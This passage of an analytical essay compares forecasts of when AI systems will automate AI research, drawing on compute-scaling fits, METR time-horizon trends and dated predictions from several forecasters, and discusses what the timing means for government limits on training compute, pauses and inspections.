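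The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, and the largest models fell somewhat below the line. Many other models of progress would also predict a straight line. The result therefore supports one part of the theory, the effect of training compute when methods stay the same. It doesn't address the more disputed part, whether algorithmic progress slows when growth in experiment compute does.

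One forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI system that can complete one-month tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay for one-month tasks is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown. If the shortfall among the largest models reflects a real trend, the delays grow, and one-week tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two.

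### How results from 2026 compare

Progress has since been faster than a fixed ratio to compute would predict. The early 2026 essay *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons in METR's updated data had doubled about every three and a half months since 2024. That is about tenfold growth a year, while compute had historically grown three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

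This could be a temporary boost. Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so companies could increase it much faster than their total compute. The essay predicts that the pace will drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending. Even then, two years at the faster pace would leave horizons about ten times as long as on the old trend, and companies would gain roughly two years of progress without buying chips any faster. One reader thought the slowdown might have started already. On METR's chart for 80% reliability, progress stalled after GPT-4, jumped as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3.

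A reader of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* on LessWrong calculated that, with a doubling time of 125 days, AI systems would reach even 80% reliability on one-month tasks by February 2029. Whitfill and colleagues expected a compute slowdown to delay that milestone by seven years, but if that doubling time holds, AI systems will reach it before the slowdown has had much effect.

Whether the trend is holding has become hard to check because the test tasks are too short. According to a copy of Anthropic's June essay posted on 53AI, METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks can measure. *Over eight months of progress in two* instead converts the model's score on a general capability index into a horizon of 87 hours.

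METR later found that Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is also hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio. But Whitfill and colleagues' model uses total research compute, which includes experiments. If Anthropic moved many chips to experiments, as Tadepalli infers, their model could explain part of the acceleration. In that case, a chip shortage would slow software progress considerably.

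### Dated forecasts

In the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI systems take over research before chip supply slows them down, because the compute forecast has the leading company's stock of chips growing quickly through 2027. When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median dates were somewhat later.

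The group has changed its dates several times since. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to "around 2030" after progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. In April 2026 he moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August it was November 2027. His two co-authors gave medians of January 2029 and January 2030 that August, using the same model and much the same evidence. Eli Lifland, whose median was January 2030, gave an 80% interval of June 2027 to October 2070.

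METR's assessment of Anthropic then moved the whole group. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. They reached this date in several ways:

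- Extending the recent pace of improvement in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the inputs.
- Extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. People may overstate their productivity, but growth could also be faster than exponential.
- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much research Claude leads gives late 2027.
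- Keeping only the simulated futures in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 gives a median of February 2027. The date moves later if they also require a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

These results are less independent than they seem, because several rely on METR's assessment or on reports from Anthropic's own staff. The simulated futures are especially doubtful. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. An outcome that unlikely suggests a fault in the model, and the group is still looking for one. Filtering the model's output keeps its most extreme runs but doesn't correct any fault in the model.

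The figures for research led by Claude have a different weakness, because a person still supervises the work and supplies a high-level request. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If the odds kept growing at that rate, Claude would lead over 90% of the work by February 2027. But Anthropic found no fully autonomous work in any area it measured, so forecasters have no trend towards full autonomy to extend. They have to assume that full autonomy will follow soon after AI systems lead most tasks.

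Anthropic's Jack Clark estimates a 30% chance that an AI system will train a more powerful successor with no human involvement by 2027, and about a 60% chance by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. He argues mainly from benchmark trends, so his case depends on success on benchmarks carrying over to research that nobody has specified in advance.

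Nesov expects a longer wait, with a median of 2032–33 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He puts the chance at about 10% a year from 2027 to 2032, and lower afterwards. Most of his probability comes from unknown breakthroughs, or from abilities that improve more than expected with more compute. He thinks each new level of compute makes some advances easy, while others need years of human conceptual work, so fewer easy advances appear each year when compute grows more slowly. The prospect of automating routine research didn't change his dates much, because he sees it as one way early AGI could happen, not as a reason to think it more likely.

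Ryan Greenblatt has also doubted the earliest dates. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he expected Anthropic's prediction to be clearly wrong by mid-2027. He thought that by early 2027 AI might roughly double the speed of research engineering and usually complete a full day's engineering task on its own. But he wrote in April 2026 that he would radically shorten his timelines if AI had really made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Cotra now infers a roughly tenfold gain from METR's findings, which would exceed that threshold if she is right.

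| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2027 most likely, medians later |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI trains its successor without people | 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated coder | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 |
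| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Nesov, 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | Median 2032–33 |

### What do the forecasters disagree about?

Differing forecasts of chip supply explain little of the disagreement about when research automation will arrive. Dean and Nesov both expect the leading companies' compute to keep growing quickly through 2027, so either forecast is compatible with automation that year. The date of the slowdown matters much more to Nesov's argument, because he thinks automation will probably arrive after growth slows.

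The formula gives a rough estimate of the gap that each date implies. If research automation is about a year away and training compute grows 3.9-fold in that time, the remaining gap is about 12-fold with threefold software progress and 39-fold with tenfold progress. With 27-fold progress, the highest rate that Cotra infers, it is about 100-fold. If software progress starts at threefold a year, Nesov's median date implies a gap of 40,000- to 450,000-fold, depending on how much that progress slows along with compute growth. He didn't derive his date this way, and he was forecasting a broader milestone. Still, the implied gaps differ at least 400-fold, far more than any disagreement about chip supply could explain.

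Whitfill and colleagues disagree mainly about multipliers with those who expect software to speed up on its own. Forecasters have also misjudged multipliers badly before. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the writer Scott Alexander's review of older forecasts by Cotra and Tom Davidson. Both came close on spending and on computation per dollar, but they expected algorithms to improve 30% a year when the actual rate was 200%, or threefold. With 3.9-fold annual hardware growth, that error alone would lengthen the estimated time to close a 1,000-fold gap from 2.8 years to 4.3.

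More data may not settle these arguments quickly. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau as AI does more of the research. It links these expectations to different assumptions about how AI research works. Someone who thinks judgement is the bottleneck can accept that Claude leads 26% of the work and still expect research automation to take a long time.

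### What does the order change for governments?

A government can try to control automated research through the large computing sites where companies train their models. Whether this works depends on how much compute a system capable of research needs, and for how long.

Suppose the first research-capable system takes a training run of 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2029, and the law requires a licence for runs above 10²⁸. If the compute needed to build a comparable system falls threefold a year, another developer could do it without a licence within two years. If it falls tenfold a year, they could do it in less than one. The government could keep lowering the limit, but it would have to inspect more and more sites, many of them doing ordinary work. If multipliers had already made it possible to train research-capable systems with little compute before anyone built one, the limit might never cover them.

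If the gap is large and multipliers are slow, supervising the largest sites looks much more practical. Nesov thinks a training system of about 2 gigawatts would be enough to stay on the compute trend in 2028–29, and even that would be very hard to hide. Only a few companies could afford one, and a chip shortage would keep others from building their own. Inspectors could then watch the developers most likely to build the first research-capable system.

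Large sites would still matter if training took less compute, because running AI researchers also requires chips. Dean forecasts that at the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million AI researchers at 50 times human speed on 6% of its compute. That 6% is roughly a million H100-equivalents, more than most organisations could obtain. A small group that copied such a system could run some AI researchers, but too few to match a leading company's workforce. However, methods that reduce the compute needed to run models would shrink this advantage too, and a few capable copies could be enough for dangerous work outside AI research.

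Secrecy, such as Anthropic's redactions from METR's report, could also keep compute requirements high for everyone else. But Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Whoever stole the model could skip the training run and avoid any limit that applied only to training.

Limits on training runs also miss the experiments in which researchers find new multipliers. Tadepalli argues that his account of Anthropic's acceleration supports rules that restrict research compute. If extra experiments caused much of the speed-up, such rules would directly slow the discovery of multipliers. To enforce them, inspectors would need to know how chips were used as well as how many there were. Companies can measure this use to some extent. Anthropic reported that about 6% of its AI research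 compute went to safety work in one week of July. But a company could label an experiment as safety work or customer service, and outsiders would need access to its records to check.

A temporary cap has another drawback if it comes while chips are still plentiful. If the compute available for the largest runs kept growing 3.9-fold a year, a developer could start a run 15 times larger as soon as a two-year cap ended. If the cap came during a chip shortage, with compute growing 1.7-fold a year, the jump would be only about threefold. Supporters of an early cap can reply that two years might be enough to develop better safety methods and ways of checking compliance, and that waiting for the shortage would be useless if automated research came first.

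Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they expect research automation in 2027 and think companies are not on track to make the systems involved safe. But one of them, Kokotajlo, moved his date from around 2030 to 2027 within a year, so a government that based a costly, lasting restriction on any one of his forecasts might have had to reconsider it a few months later. CSET recommends preparing now even though experts disagree about how likely the extreme scenarios are. Reporting rules and trained inspectors would be useful whether automation arrives in 2027 or 2033, and a government would need time to put both in place.
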